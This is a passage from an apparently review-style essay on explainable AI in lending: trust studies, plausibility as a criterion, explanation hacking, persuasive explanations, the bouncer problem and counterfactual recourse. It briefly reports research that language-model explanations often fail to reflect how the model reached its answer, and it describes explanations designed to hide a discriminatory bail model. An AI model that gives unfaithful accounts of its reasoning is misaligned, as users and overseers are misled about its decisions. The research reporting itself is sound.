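Higher reported trust can accompany worse decisions. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who said they trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong ingredient choices, but no more likely to follow its right ones. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were a quarter of a point more confident in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the output of the eight-input model, but they followed it no more closely. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh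 and colleagues repeated the experiment with lower prices, the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

Explanations don't reliably raise reported trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, 60 of which measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires. They found a correlation of about 0.19 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it. Squaring the correlation shows that explainability accounted for less than 4% of the variation in trust. The results varied widely between studies.

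People may trust or distrust a system for reasons that have nothing to do with how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculations did little to change participants' experience of the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed researchers had built it, not a company out for profit. Atf and Lewis also distinguish trust enforcement from trust empowerment. The first means giving people selected information to make them trust a system, and the second means giving them everything relevant so they can decide for themselves, but both could produce the same score on a questionnaire.

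If ratings of trust or satisfaction measured the quality of an explanation, people should at least rate a useful explanation above an empty one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this with chess puzzles. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles with an assistant that recommended a move after each mistake, then tried up to five without help. One group got only the recommendations. A second also got empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third also got useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which name a tactic the player can use again.

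Satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the groups, including the one without explanations, so the data don't support the abstract's claim that most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality. Participants also didn't rate the useful explanations as more informative than the empty ones. Yet those who had received useful explanations did significantly better on the unaided puzzles than those who had received empty ones, averaging 0.129 against 0.102 on a measure that rewarded speed and few mistakes. The group without explanations averaged 0.110, not significantly different from the group with useful explanations.

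These results are shaky. Shymanski and colleagues analyzed the unaided puzzles of only 70 people, after removing unfinished, slow and error-filled attempts, and a larger experiment might find differences in satisfaction that this one missed. The screen also blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed people. And the assistant always recommended the best move, so nobody had to notice a mistake. Still, the study is a good argument against relying on ratings alone, because a developer with only the questionnaires would have had no reason to prefer the useful explanations.

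### Explanations that only have to look right

Developers often judge explanations by their plausibility, or how convincing they are to people. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) criticises this practice and cites a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, the most popular of twelve criteria.

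Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people whether an explanation seems reasonable, or by calculating how closely it matches what a person marked. Suppose a doctor marks the 100 pixels of a scan that show a tumour, and an explanation highlights 100 pixels, 60 of which the doctor also marked. A common measure divides the number of shared pixels by the number in either set, which gives 60/140, or 0.43.

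But the model may rely on different evidence from the doctor. Suppose it relied on a label in the corner of the scan that shows which hospital took it. An accurate explanation would highlight the label and score zero, while a false one that highlighted the tumour would score well. Developers usually have several reasonably accurate explanations to choose from, and choosing the most plausible makes wrong predictions look better too. The critique calls a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction misleading because it encourages people to accept the mistake. It also cites an experiment with 47 law students in which carefully chosen explanations raised trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

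This undermines the checking that the user-trust aim depends on. In the earlier example, 16 of the system's 20 errors came with odd reasons, and the officer could be 95% confident that the system was right when its reasons looked sensible. If the developer makes the explanations more plausible, so that only 4 of the 20 errors come with odd reasons, the officer can be only 83% confident when the reasons look sensible.

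*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* recommends testing how closely plausibility tracks something the user needs to know, such as whether a prediction is right, and improving explanations on that basis. It does not conclude that odd-looking reasons are useless. An explanation method would do well by this test if its explanations looked plausible for right predictions and implausible for wrong ones.

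### Reasons written by language models

Plausibility matters more now that language models can explain their answers in fluent prose. According to research cited by Afroogh and colleagues, a model's explanation makes people rely more on its answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. The explanation also often fails to reflect how the model reached that answer, even when the model appears to reason step by step.

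For the law questions in their experiment, Bansal and colleagues found no software that could write reasonable explanations, so they used short arguments written by people, including arguments for wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, people who read an argument for its answer did worse than people who saw only its confidence level. A language model can now write such an argument for any loan decision, including a mistaken one, so it could mislead a loan officer in the same way.

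The AI in that experiment answered 65% of the law questions correctly, about the same as the participants. Current language models are far better at this kind of question. Their mistakes will often be ones the person would have made too, and people are unlikely to question a persuasive explanation for such a mistake.

People don't accept every fluent explanation, though. Afroogh and colleagues also describe research on chatbots that apologised for biased behaviour. When a chatbot explained its sexist output, some participants thought it was justifying the output or blaming the training data instead of taking responsibility, and in these cases more explanation led to less trust.

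### Where explanations help

The best case for explanations comes from a second look at the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues used. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) noticed that most participants never learned whether their decisions were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people were told the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions, without practice.

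Feedback made a clear difference only when the AI gave explanations. Without feedback, people given explanations did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.31. With feedback, they did better by 0.30. A plausible reason is that someone who learns the right answer after each case can discover which explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

The evidence is still thin, because only 24 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and their gain is uncertain enough that it could be zero. No study in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so something else about those studies might explain the difference. Participants in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues also learned the right answer after every question. With explanations, they outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but they did just as well when shown only a confidence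 figure. When people get feedback, explanations may therefore help no more than a much simpler display.

Loan officers would rarely get such feedback, since approved applicants take months or years to repay and refused ones never get the chance. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or missing feedback hinders learning. The lender could get some of the missing feedback by approving people it would normally refuse, but that costs money and could leave borrowers with debts they can't repay.

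Explanations also seem to suit some tasks better than others. On the book reviews, people who saw explanations caught more of the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. The opposite happened with beer reviews and law questions. Bansal and colleagues think this is because most people could get those particular book reviews right without help. After seeing the AI make a few obvious mistakes, participants may have learned to rely on it less. One participant reported giving up on its advice after getting two answers wrong.

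The form of the explanation also has to suit the task. In a medical image experiment Haag describes, people performed better and with less mental effort when explanations covered why the AI gave a particular answer than when they covered how the model worked as a whole. In an investment task, similar explanations changed how people weighed information and sometimes made their decisions worse. Counterfactuals may be better for exploring or learning than for quick decisions. That would fit the chess result, where the useful explanations taught people something to apply later.

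An explanation is therefore most likely to help an officer when it points to a mistake they know enough to recognize. For example, they might know that the applicant has just paid off a debt. But if the formula misjudges how often people with irregular incomes repay, and the officer has no better estimate, a list of inputs won't reveal the error.

### No applicants in the room

Almost all this evidence is about the people who use an AI's advice. Misjudging a beer review in an experiment harms nobody, so researchers can reasonably count all mistakes equally. In lending, an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan may lose a home or a business. Average accuracy can hide a rise in wrongful refusals, as it did in the hundred loan decisions, or mistakes that fall mostly on one neighbourhood. The pooled results of Haag and of Vaccaro and colleagues are such averages.

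Researchers can't easily count wrongful refusals separately, because a lender's records show repayment only for people who got loans. An experiment built on those records leaves out the applicants the lender refused, the people most affected by its mistakes.

A few studies take the applicant's point of view, but their participants have little at stake. In *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) asked seven people from the researcher's neighbourhood and wider circle of friends to submit imaginary loan applications. The system answered with feature attributions, context written by a language model, or no explanation. One participant could tell that income mattered more than sex, but not how much more. Another complained that an explanation didn't match what the system had done, and a third wanted to ask it questions. These comments give designers useful hints, but seven people who don't need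 a loan can't show how someone reacts to a real refusal, or whether an explanation helps them get it reversed.

A more informative trial would take place at a lender. Researchers could give explanations to loan officers in some randomly chosen branches and not in others, then record how many people each branch refused, how many of them complained, and how many refusals the lender reversed. Applicants who never realised that anything had gone wrong wouldn't complain, so the researchers would also need to contact a sample of the people refused. Only the lender can identify those people, so the trial would need its cooperation.

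## How the organisation that supplies an explanation shapes it

A lender that explains its decisions also controls what the explanations contain. It picks the method, decides who sees the results, and chooses which of several true explanations to give loan officers and applicants.

An organisation can choose among several explanations of the same decision, because different methods, and even a single method, can produce different ones, as Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou point out. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, adds that developers choose the training data and the model, and currently have little interest in explanations that cast doubt on their own systems. *X-Hacking* describes analysts' incentive to search equally defensible models for one whose explanation supports the conclusion they want.

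Most choices of explanation method are probably less calculated than that. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of these methods. Asked why they had picked a particular method, 53% cited easy implementation or good documentation, 47% cited its popularity, and only 29% said that rigorous research supported it.

Money could bias a company's choice of explanation. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* considers what might happen if companies earned income from explanations. The income might encourage more companies to offer them, but it might also conflict with the legal and ethical reasons for providing them. For instance, a lender that earned commission from a debt consolidation firm would have a reason to tell refused applicants only about their debts.

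### True reasons that mislead

The imaginary lender can truthfully tell its refused applicant that an income of 45,000 would have been enough. It can send a similar letter to everyone it refuses, because under its formula a high enough income always secures the loan. It never has to mention postcodes, although a postcode risk of 1 would also have got this applicant approved.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, criticise the trend towards explanations that, like this letter, offer people feasible steps to a better result. They argue that such explanations can lead to "explanation hacking", which undermines the explanations' ethical status. *X-Hacking* treats the search for a convenient explanation as a form of p-hacking, in which a researcher analyses the same data in many ways and reports only the analysis that gave an impressive result. The reported analysis may be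 calculated correctly, but readers will take it too seriously because they don't know about the others.

It is harder to say what the lender has done wrong, since every statement in its letter is true. Leaving things out can't be the whole problem, because a complete explanation would be useless to most applicants. The lender can also reasonably argue that it told applicants about something they might be able to change, since people can sometimes earn more or pay off debts, but few can move house to get a loan.

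That defence works if the applicant only wants to know what to do next. But someone who asks why they were turned down will normally assume the answer gives the main reason, or at least doesn't leave out one that mattered as much. Compared with the average applicant, this one lost one point each for income and postcode. The letter leaves them with a false belief, which the lender could easily have predicted and benefits from. The applicant looks for overtime instead of asking why people in their area have to earn more than people elsewhere to get the same loan.

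One way to distinguish acceptable selection from hacking is to ask whether the lender could comfortably tell applicants how it selects. It could comfortably say that it mentions the change most people find easiest, but not that it mentions the reason least likely to cause a complaint.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that explanations should aim at understanding instead of feasible advice. A lender could also borrow pre-registration, a remedy for p-hacking in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the results. The lender would commit to a rule for selecting explanations before it makes any decisions, so it couldn't pick the most convenient reason in each case. But it could still choose a rule that suits it. For example, "Always cite something the applicant can change" sounds neutral but could keep postcodes out of every letter. Someone outside the lender would have to examine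 the rule too.

### Persuading people to choose worse

A misleading explanation does the most harm when people act on it. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations could persuade people to act against their own interests. They imagined a shop owner who pays to have a navigation assistant send drivers past the shop, even when another route is quicker.

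The researchers showed 50 online participants maps with several routes, each marked only with its travel time. Participants first chose a route alone, then saw an AI assistant's recommendation, typically for a longer route, and chose again. The assistants justified their recommendations in different styles, based on findings about the explanations people like. None of them gave a genuine reason for the recommended route.

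| Style | What participants read | How often they changed route | Share who wanted this assistant in their car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Long, true generalities about directness, terrain and traffic signals | Over 43% | 40% |
| Contrastive | A comparison with slower routes only | Over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | General formulas for travel time | 15% | 6% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the driver's good taste | 18% | 4% |

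Only six participants kept to their original choice every time. The two most persuasive assistants, the exhaustive and the contrastive, were also the most popular. The exhaustive one gave no false information, and the contrastive one did roughly what the lender does when it mentions income but leaves out postcode.

A comparison assistant that recommended a poor route without an explanation, and listed the routes in a table by speed, changed people's choices only 10.7% of the time. The table may have helped people resist the recommendation as much as the missing explanation did, so the experiment can't show exactly how much of the persuasion came from the explanations. Participants also lost nothing by taking a slower imaginary route, and some may have reasonably guessed that the assistant knew about traffic. Still, applicants are in a similar position when they assume a lender has good reasons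 it hasn't mentioned.

An older experiment, reported in *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019), involved higher stakes, at least in theory. The researchers asked the 47 law students mentioned earlier what a bail model should and shouldn't consider when it predicts whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime. The students rejected race and gender above all, and most wanted the model to consider past time in jail and past failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two factors most students wanted it to consider.

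Next, 41 of the students saw either the model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each explanation reproduced at least 97% of the model's predictions.

- Of those who saw the model itself, 9.1% trusted it.
- Of those whose explanation included race, gender and the two factors they wanted, 10% did.
- Of those whose explanation included none of the four, 70% did.
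- Of those whose explanation left out race and gender but included the two factors they wanted, 88% did.

Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the gap between 10% and 88% is too large to dismiss. The last explanation also went further than the lender's letter because it cited factors the model never used. A company can build explanations that hide discrimination even when they match most of the model's predictions.

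The remaining six students could explore several explanations, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that it matters who gets to ask the questions. The lender's applicants receive one letter and can't question the model.

### Why an applicant can't check the letter

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, argue that someone who gets an explanation from the organisation that made a decision about them cannot tell whether it is true or invented. They imagine a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it was because of their white shoes. A person he turns away can check that they are wearing white shoes and that he refused them entry, but not whether he refuses everyone in white shoes.

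The same goes for someone who applies for a loan through a website. They can check that the refusal letter describes their income correctly and that its reason fits a refusal. But for any single refusal, there is always some innocent rule that would have led to the same result. An honest lender with that rule and a dishonest lender without it could send identical letters, so the applicant can't tell them apart by reading the letter. This is a mathematical result about single explanations, and it doesn't depend on how often companies lie.

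Comparing several decisions can reveal more. Suppose the lender tells the applicant, "We refused you because you earn 40,000 and owe 10,000." Someone across the road has the same income and debts but a postcode risk of 1, so they score 4 and get a loan. Together, the two decisions prove that something other than income and debt counted. Le Merrer and Trédan show that such a pair must exist whenever a model's decisions depend on an input the company wants to hide.

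But a pair like this can be hard to find. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers. They took 50 customers and gave each one the employment, age, sex and personal status, and status as a foreigner of each of the others in turn. The predicted credit risk changed in only 4.25% of cases. When they replaced only sex and personal status, it changed in 0.27%.

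If each comparison has a probability p of exposing the hidden input, the probability that n independent comparisons all miss it is

(1 − p)^n

Bringing this below 1% takes 107 comparisons at 4.25% and about 1,700 at 0.27%. Le Merrer and Trédan's own estimates are higher, at 160 and 2,555. No applicant can send a lender that many applications, and the lender could block anyone who tried. Even if none of the comparisons found a problem, that would not prove the lender was hiding nothing.

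However, these figures come from models that relied only slightly on the four characteristics. Le Merrer and Trédan note that strong discrimination is easier to expose because it changes more decisions. The problem is also specific to people outside the company, since a regulator with access to the lender's model and records could look for the postcode term.

They suggest two ways to help outsiders. One is a cryptographic protocol that might check whether an explanation came from the model that made the decision. Customers of cloud storage companies can already use a similar protocol to check whether the company still holds their files, but in 2019 they knew of none for explanations. Such a protocol would catch an invented reason, but the lender's letter about income would pass because it is true.

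The other remedy is for people to pool what they observe. Researchers ran 43 Uber accounts at the same time to study how the company raised prices when demand was high. Refused and approved applicants could similarly compare their results, which might reveal the role of postcodes even if no letter mentioned them. They would have to share details of their finances, though, and Le Merrer and Trédan warn that anyone who published the results would need to protect the applicants' privacy.

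There is some evidence for the worry about concealment. Le Merrer and Trédan cite an investigation of Facebook's button that told people why they were seeing an advertisement. The investigators found that the button's explanations were incomplete and could be misleading.

### Who gets the explanations

A company's own engineers don't have this problem. They can query the model as often as they like, and they gain nothing by deceiving themselves. They also seem to receive most of the explanations.

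The best-known evidence comes from *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), a study summarised by Brookings that drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. The other 30 or so, at about 20 companies, universities and non-profit organisations, discussed how explanations were used in practice. Bhatt and colleagues often use "end users" to mean the people affected by a model, who are decision subjects in the lending case.

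Engineers, who used explanations to debug their own models, were the most common recipients, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Of eight deployments the study lists in detail, five served engineers, three served staff who worked with the model's output, and none served the people affected. One organisation produced counterfactuals about applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. Its engineers used them, though it hoped to later show applicants how to correct their mistakes.

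Many of these organisations thought their explanations weren't good enough to show anyone else, and the interviews don't suggest that they were mostly trying to hide something. Some methods took too long to run, and some explanations risked revealing private data. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the method kept picking out drivers who were unlike any others. One research scientist recalled that managers had "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, which sometimes became a formality.

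Some organisations also seemed to select explanations that people would find plausible. A company that explained credit models for banks preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's results didn't match human intuition. Organisations generally treated expert opinion as the standard for a correct explanation, and some had experts review explanations before anyone else saw them. Such reviews may catch errors, but they may also remove the odd-looking reasons that would have warned a loan officer about a bad recommendation.

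Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that promotes good practice, so they were not typical. The study also predates the spread of language models. Newer evidence suggests some change but doesn't show how much. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that companies have used explanation tools more since 2023, and that practitioners increasingly adapt the results to show what is most relevant to their audience. An applicant may get a clearer letter as a result, but the company still decides what counts as relevant.

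In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 62% of respondents had intended their explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners, 50% for experts in other fields and 29% for non-experts, with more than one answer allowed. That looks like a wider audience than in 2020, but about 71% of respondents worked at universities and only 18% in industry. They also reported their intended audience, which may differ from who, if anyone, received the explanations, and a non-expert isn't necessarily someone a system has made a decision about. Only 9% of respondents named compliance with regulations as a goal.

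Technical obstacles also remain. In the same survey, 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and as many had trouble understanding results or explaining them to end users. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), based on interviews with practitioners and academics, also identifies judging the quality of explanations as a key challenge. These findings don't show that the people affected have become the main audience.

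### When the supplier depends on another supplier

A lender that buys its model can pass on only what the seller tells it about the model. The supply chain is longer with language models. One company may train a model, a second may adapt it into a product, and a third may use the product to answer customers.

Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders’ Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people at ten private organisations about what they needed to know. They included developers, designers, product managers, legal staff and users of the finished systems. About 53% mentioned the decisions behind a model's design, and 47% mentioned the system's reasons for an output. Only 2% mentioned measures of fairness.

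People wanted different things from explanations depending on their jobs. Developers wanted technical details that would help them choose and fix models. Product managers and user experience staff emphasised telling customers enough to win them over, or showing ethics boards that the company was behaving responsibly. These aims give a company reason to provide explanations, but also to make them flattering.

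Information also failed to pass between organisations. Staff who tested models for quality said they needed to know about the eventual users to check for social biases, but their position in the chain gave them no access to those users. Others said business secrets, the risk of attacks and the speed of development made it hard to report technical details. Several people who deployed AI systems admitted they didn't know what harms the systems might cause, so they couldn't ask the right questions.

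Balayn and colleagues recruited participants through their professional network. A low percentage may only mean that participants didn't think of a subject, and the researchers draw a similar conclusion. People can't ask for information they have never heard of, so what they say they want is a poor basis for deciding what companies must disclose. One participant believed that a transparent system would necessarily be fair. A lender that relied on this person's wishes might publish its formula but still use postcodes in it.

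### When debugging helps the people affected

If engineers use explanations to build a better system, everyone it makes decisions about can benefit. Engineers also have the access needed to check what they find. This is a good reply to the complaint that they get most of the explanations.

One company that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had trained a model to detect raised cheeks in videos of drivers. Explanations showed that the model was relying on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The model's accuracy alone might not have revealed this, and a driver who received a letter about the result could have done little about it.

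In lending, the reply works best when the same mistake hurts both sides. Suppose an explanation shows that the model still counts debts people have already repaid. The lender is refusing loans to good customers and losing their business, so its engineers have good reason to fix the mistake. But as with other wrongful refusals, the lender may never notice the loss.

The postcode term is different. If people in high-risk postcodes do default slightly more often, an engineer who sees that postcode lowered a score will conclude that the model is working. Removing the term might make predictions worse and cost the lender money. The applicants object to the rule itself, so debugging won't help them unless someone has told the engineers to treat unfairness as a fault.

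A more capable system may also be bad for the people it is used on. Bhatt and colleagues warn that explanations can help malicious users improve harmful systems. They note that several companies used explanations to improve content moderation in ways that might worry some of the people affected. A lender could use explanations to better identify the borrowers who will pay the most in late fees.

Even a repair that everyone welcomes comes too late for some people. If the engineers correct the debt records in June, people who apply in July will benefit, but those refused in May will benefit only if the lender reopens their cases or tells them enough to ask it to.

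## How an explanation helps a person change or challenge a decision

An applicant whom the lender refused in May can improve their finances and apply again, or show that the refusal was a mistake and get it reversed. Researchers call the first option recourse and the second contestability. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that the two start from opposite assumptions. Someone who wants recourse accepts the refusal and trusts the lender's advice about what to change, while someone who contests it suspects an error that the lender may not want them to find.

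An explanation that helps a person change a decision can be bad for challenging it, and the reverse is also true. For example, if a lender rejects an applicant because it counted a debt they had already repaid, advice to earn 5,000 more may lead them to work overtime for a loan they should already have received, instead of challenging the error.

### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues turn the search for a counterfactual into a calculation. Let x be the applicant's actual inputs, f the model that scores them, and y′ the score the applicant needs. A computer looks for the alternative inputs x′ that minimise

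λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the new score is from the target, and d measures how far the new inputs are from the old ones. λ sets how much reaching the target matters. The computer solves the problem, then repeatedly raises λ and solves it again until the score is close enough to the target.

The distance d needs a common scale, because 5,000 of income and one point of postcode risk aren't directly comparable. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that input typically varies in the data, then adding up the results:

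d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To find it for income, the lender takes the median income, works out how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Suppose it comes to 10,000 for income, 5,000 for debt and 1 for postcode risk. The three changes that would have raised the refused applicant's score from 3 to 4 then compare as follows:

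- 5,000 more income, a distance of 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5
- 3,333 less debt, a distance of 3,333 / 5,000 = 0.67
- a postcode risk of 1, a distance of 1 / 1 = 1

The search finds the income change because it is the smallest. With λ at 1, it stops at an income of 43,750 because the last quarter of a point isn't worth the extra distance. With λ at 10, it reaches 44,875, and gets closer to 45,000 as λ grows.

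Now imagine a second lender with the same formula, whose customers' debts vary twice as much. The debt change now has a distance of only 0.33, so this lender would tell the same applicant to pay off debt. Neither lender has learned anything about which change the applicant would find easier. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) makes the same point with two lenders whose data imply different exchange rates between salary and years in a job.

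A poorly chosen measure of distance can also lead to impossible suggestions. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. When they measured distance by squaring the raw changes, one student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Exam scores cover a much wider range than grade averages, so even an impossible change in grades counted as small.

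Dividing by the MAD fixed this. The counterfactuals then changed only the exam score for white students, but both the exam score and race for black students. A white student could not have learned from theirs that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

### Being able to plan

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, explain that this information matters because a person's other plans can depend on one decision. Someone may want a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a better job, and the job to support a family. If a lender refuses the loan, the rest of the plan fails too, and the person can only make a new one if they know what would get a different answer. The paper cites a study from New Jersey, where the state often suspends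 driving licences for reasons unrelated to safety. Of the people who lost their licences, 42% lost their jobs. Of those, 45% couldn't find another job, and 88% of those who did earned less.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano compare recourse to friendship. A friend is valuable partly because they would help you if things went wrong, even if things never do. Similarly, people with recourse know they could recover if a lender or an employer turned them down, so they can make long-term plans without constant worry. They also argue, for readers who follow Kant, that if human dignity depends on choosing one's own goals and directing one's own life, people need to understand the rules that stand in their way.

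They use "recourse" broadly, to include appeals against mistakes. But their argument supports using an explanation either to change a decision or to challenge it, since it's as hard to plan around a lender that never corrects its errors as around one whose rules nobody knows.

If planning is the main benefit, though, a letter after the refusal comes rather late, because the applicant could have planned better with the same information a year earlier. Barocas and colleagues mention one tool that could provide it, a Credit Karma simulator that lets people explore how changes would affect their credit score.

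Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) argue in *From Explanation to Recommendation* that recourse is a matter of recommendation rather than explanation. They judge recommendations by the capability approach, an ethical theory about what people are really able to do and be. By this standard, an accurate counterfactual is still bad advice if it gives the applicant no option they could actually take.

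### When the applicant follows the advice

To give useful advice, the lender has to know which inputs people can change. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that some people may be unable to make changes that a designer might reasonably assume anyone can make, such as paying off debt or opening a savings account. Some Americans have student loans with such high interest that they may never pay them down, and bankruptcy rarely clears this kind of debt. An undocumented immigrant may not be able to open the account. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want panels of experts and affected people to decide which changes are realistic, instead of leaving it to programmers.

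The calculation also assumes a person can change each input without affecting the others. Barocas and colleagues show how this goes wrong when a lender considers both income and time in the current job. Suppose the imaginary lender adds half a point for each year in the job and raises its approval line from 4 to 5. After two years in their job, the applicant now scores 4, and the lender correctly tells them that 5,000 more in income would be enough for approval.

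| What the applicant does | Income | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40,000 | 2 | 4 |
| Moves to a better-paid job | 45,000 | 0 | 4 |
| Stays for a year and gets a small raise | 42,500 | 3 | 5 |

An applicant who gets the recommended raise by changing jobs is refused again with exactly the same score, while one who stays in the same job gets the loan with half that raise. If the letter mentioned only income, the applicant who changed jobs may not know that time in the job counted.

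Wachter and colleagues admit that they treat inputs as independent. They say that working out how the inputs affect one another is very hard, and that explaining it to the public is harder still. They also argue that independence is a sensible assumption for someone checking their data for mistakes, since a wrong figure for debt needn't come with a wrong figure for income. This defence is stronger when counterfactuals are used to contest a decision than when they are used to plan a career.

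Good advice can become outdated because lenders retrain their models when the economy changes, or when many borrowers change their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. An applicant might spend a year reaching an income of 45,000 and find that it is no longer enough for approval. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so the lender would have to approve this applicant anyway. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest putting an expiry date on the advice, or applying whichever of the old and new rules is more lenient.

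If a recession has made people on 45,000 much less likely to repay, keeping these promises would force the lender to make loans it expects to go bad and would leave some borrowers with debts they can't afford. An expiry date limits this harm while still giving applicants time to act.

In some models, a change also helps an applicant only up to a point. Barocas and colleagues imagine one in which having two to four years in a job helps but having five or more does not, so an applicant who waits too long could do worse. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, so an applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may not realise that a different change would have got them a cheap one. The lender chooses which rate to explain and could choose the most profitable.

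The lender also knows little about the rest of the applicant's life. It might advise someone to stay in a job they were about to leave for one with better health insurance. It could give better advice if it knew about their health, family and plans, but then it would have to pry into their private life to respect their choices. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox. They note that people share such details with lawyers, who have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. Lenders have no such duty, though Barocas and colleagues think lawmakers should consider one. Until lenders have that duty, it seems better for them to offer several options and let applicants choose.

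Lenders worry that applicants will game the advice. Suppose this applicant borrows 4,000 from a relative, uses it to pay off part of their recorded debt, and applies again. The score rises to 4.2 and the lender approves the loan, but the applicant still owes 10,000. This is a real objection to giving exact figures, but Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think some manipulation is justified. They give the example of an African-American job seeker who changes their name so employers will take their CV seriously. Whether such a change is cheating depends partly on whether the employer should have considered the name at all.

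### What makes a refusal wrong

An applicant who contests a refusal needs a standard for judging it a mistake. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) offers two such standards.

- A decision is normatively correct if it matches the fact that the decision maker cares about. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so it is normatively incorrect to refuse someone who would have repaid.
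- A decision is epistemically correct if it is the one that the applicant's true information supports, given how much risk the lender accepts. The lender should approve the loan when P(repays | information) > τ, where τ is the lowest probability of repayment it will tolerate.

Suppose τ is 80%, and 70 out of every 100 people with the same inputs would repay. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct, but normatively incorrect for the 70 who would repay. The lender's actual decisions can be wrong by either standard, because it must estimate the probability with an imperfect model and may have the wrong data.

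Both standards come from the lender's own aims, so a "normatively correct" decision isn't necessarily fair. Freiesleben and colleagues chose these standards because most disputes never reach a court, and a lender can't easily dismiss an applicant who shows that it has failed to meet its own standards. But a refusal that depends on postcode may be epistemically correct if people in high-risk postcodes really do repay less often. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can also contest decisions on ethical grounds, but leave those to other researchers.

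They then rank what an applicant might be able to show, from the strongest case to the weakest.

| Level | What the applicant shows | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender is wrong about whether they would repay | Facts that the model didn't consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Their true information supports approval | Wrong data, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
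| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone with similar inputs | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar inputs | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

Only the top two levels are about the applicant's own case. Almost every model makes mistakes about somebody, so the lower two give the lender little reason to reverse a particular refusal.

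### Errors somewhere nearby

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on records of German borrowers. It rejected one applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted them if they had asked for 38 more. This looks absurd because the two requests are almost identical and a larger loan should, if anything, be harder to get.

If the two requests deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them. But the acceptance could be the mistake, in which case the applicant shouldn't have had either loan. The counterfactual can't show which answer is wrong, although it does give the applicant an obvious next step, asking for 1,382.

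Freiesleben and colleagues use an artificial model to show that an explanation can reveal a real error without helping the applicant's case. The lender should approve anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but the model approves only people whose true chance is between 25% and 75%. It rightly refuses an applicant with a 20% chance. The counterfactual explanation tells this applicant that the model would have approved them if their chance were just over 25%, which would be a mistake because that is still below 50%.

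LIME reveals even less. In the same example, the model's estimate wrongly starts to fall once the true chance passes 50%. For a person whose true chance is 60%, LIME would correctly show that their strengths lower the model's estimate. Yet the model correctly approves this person and everyone similar to them.

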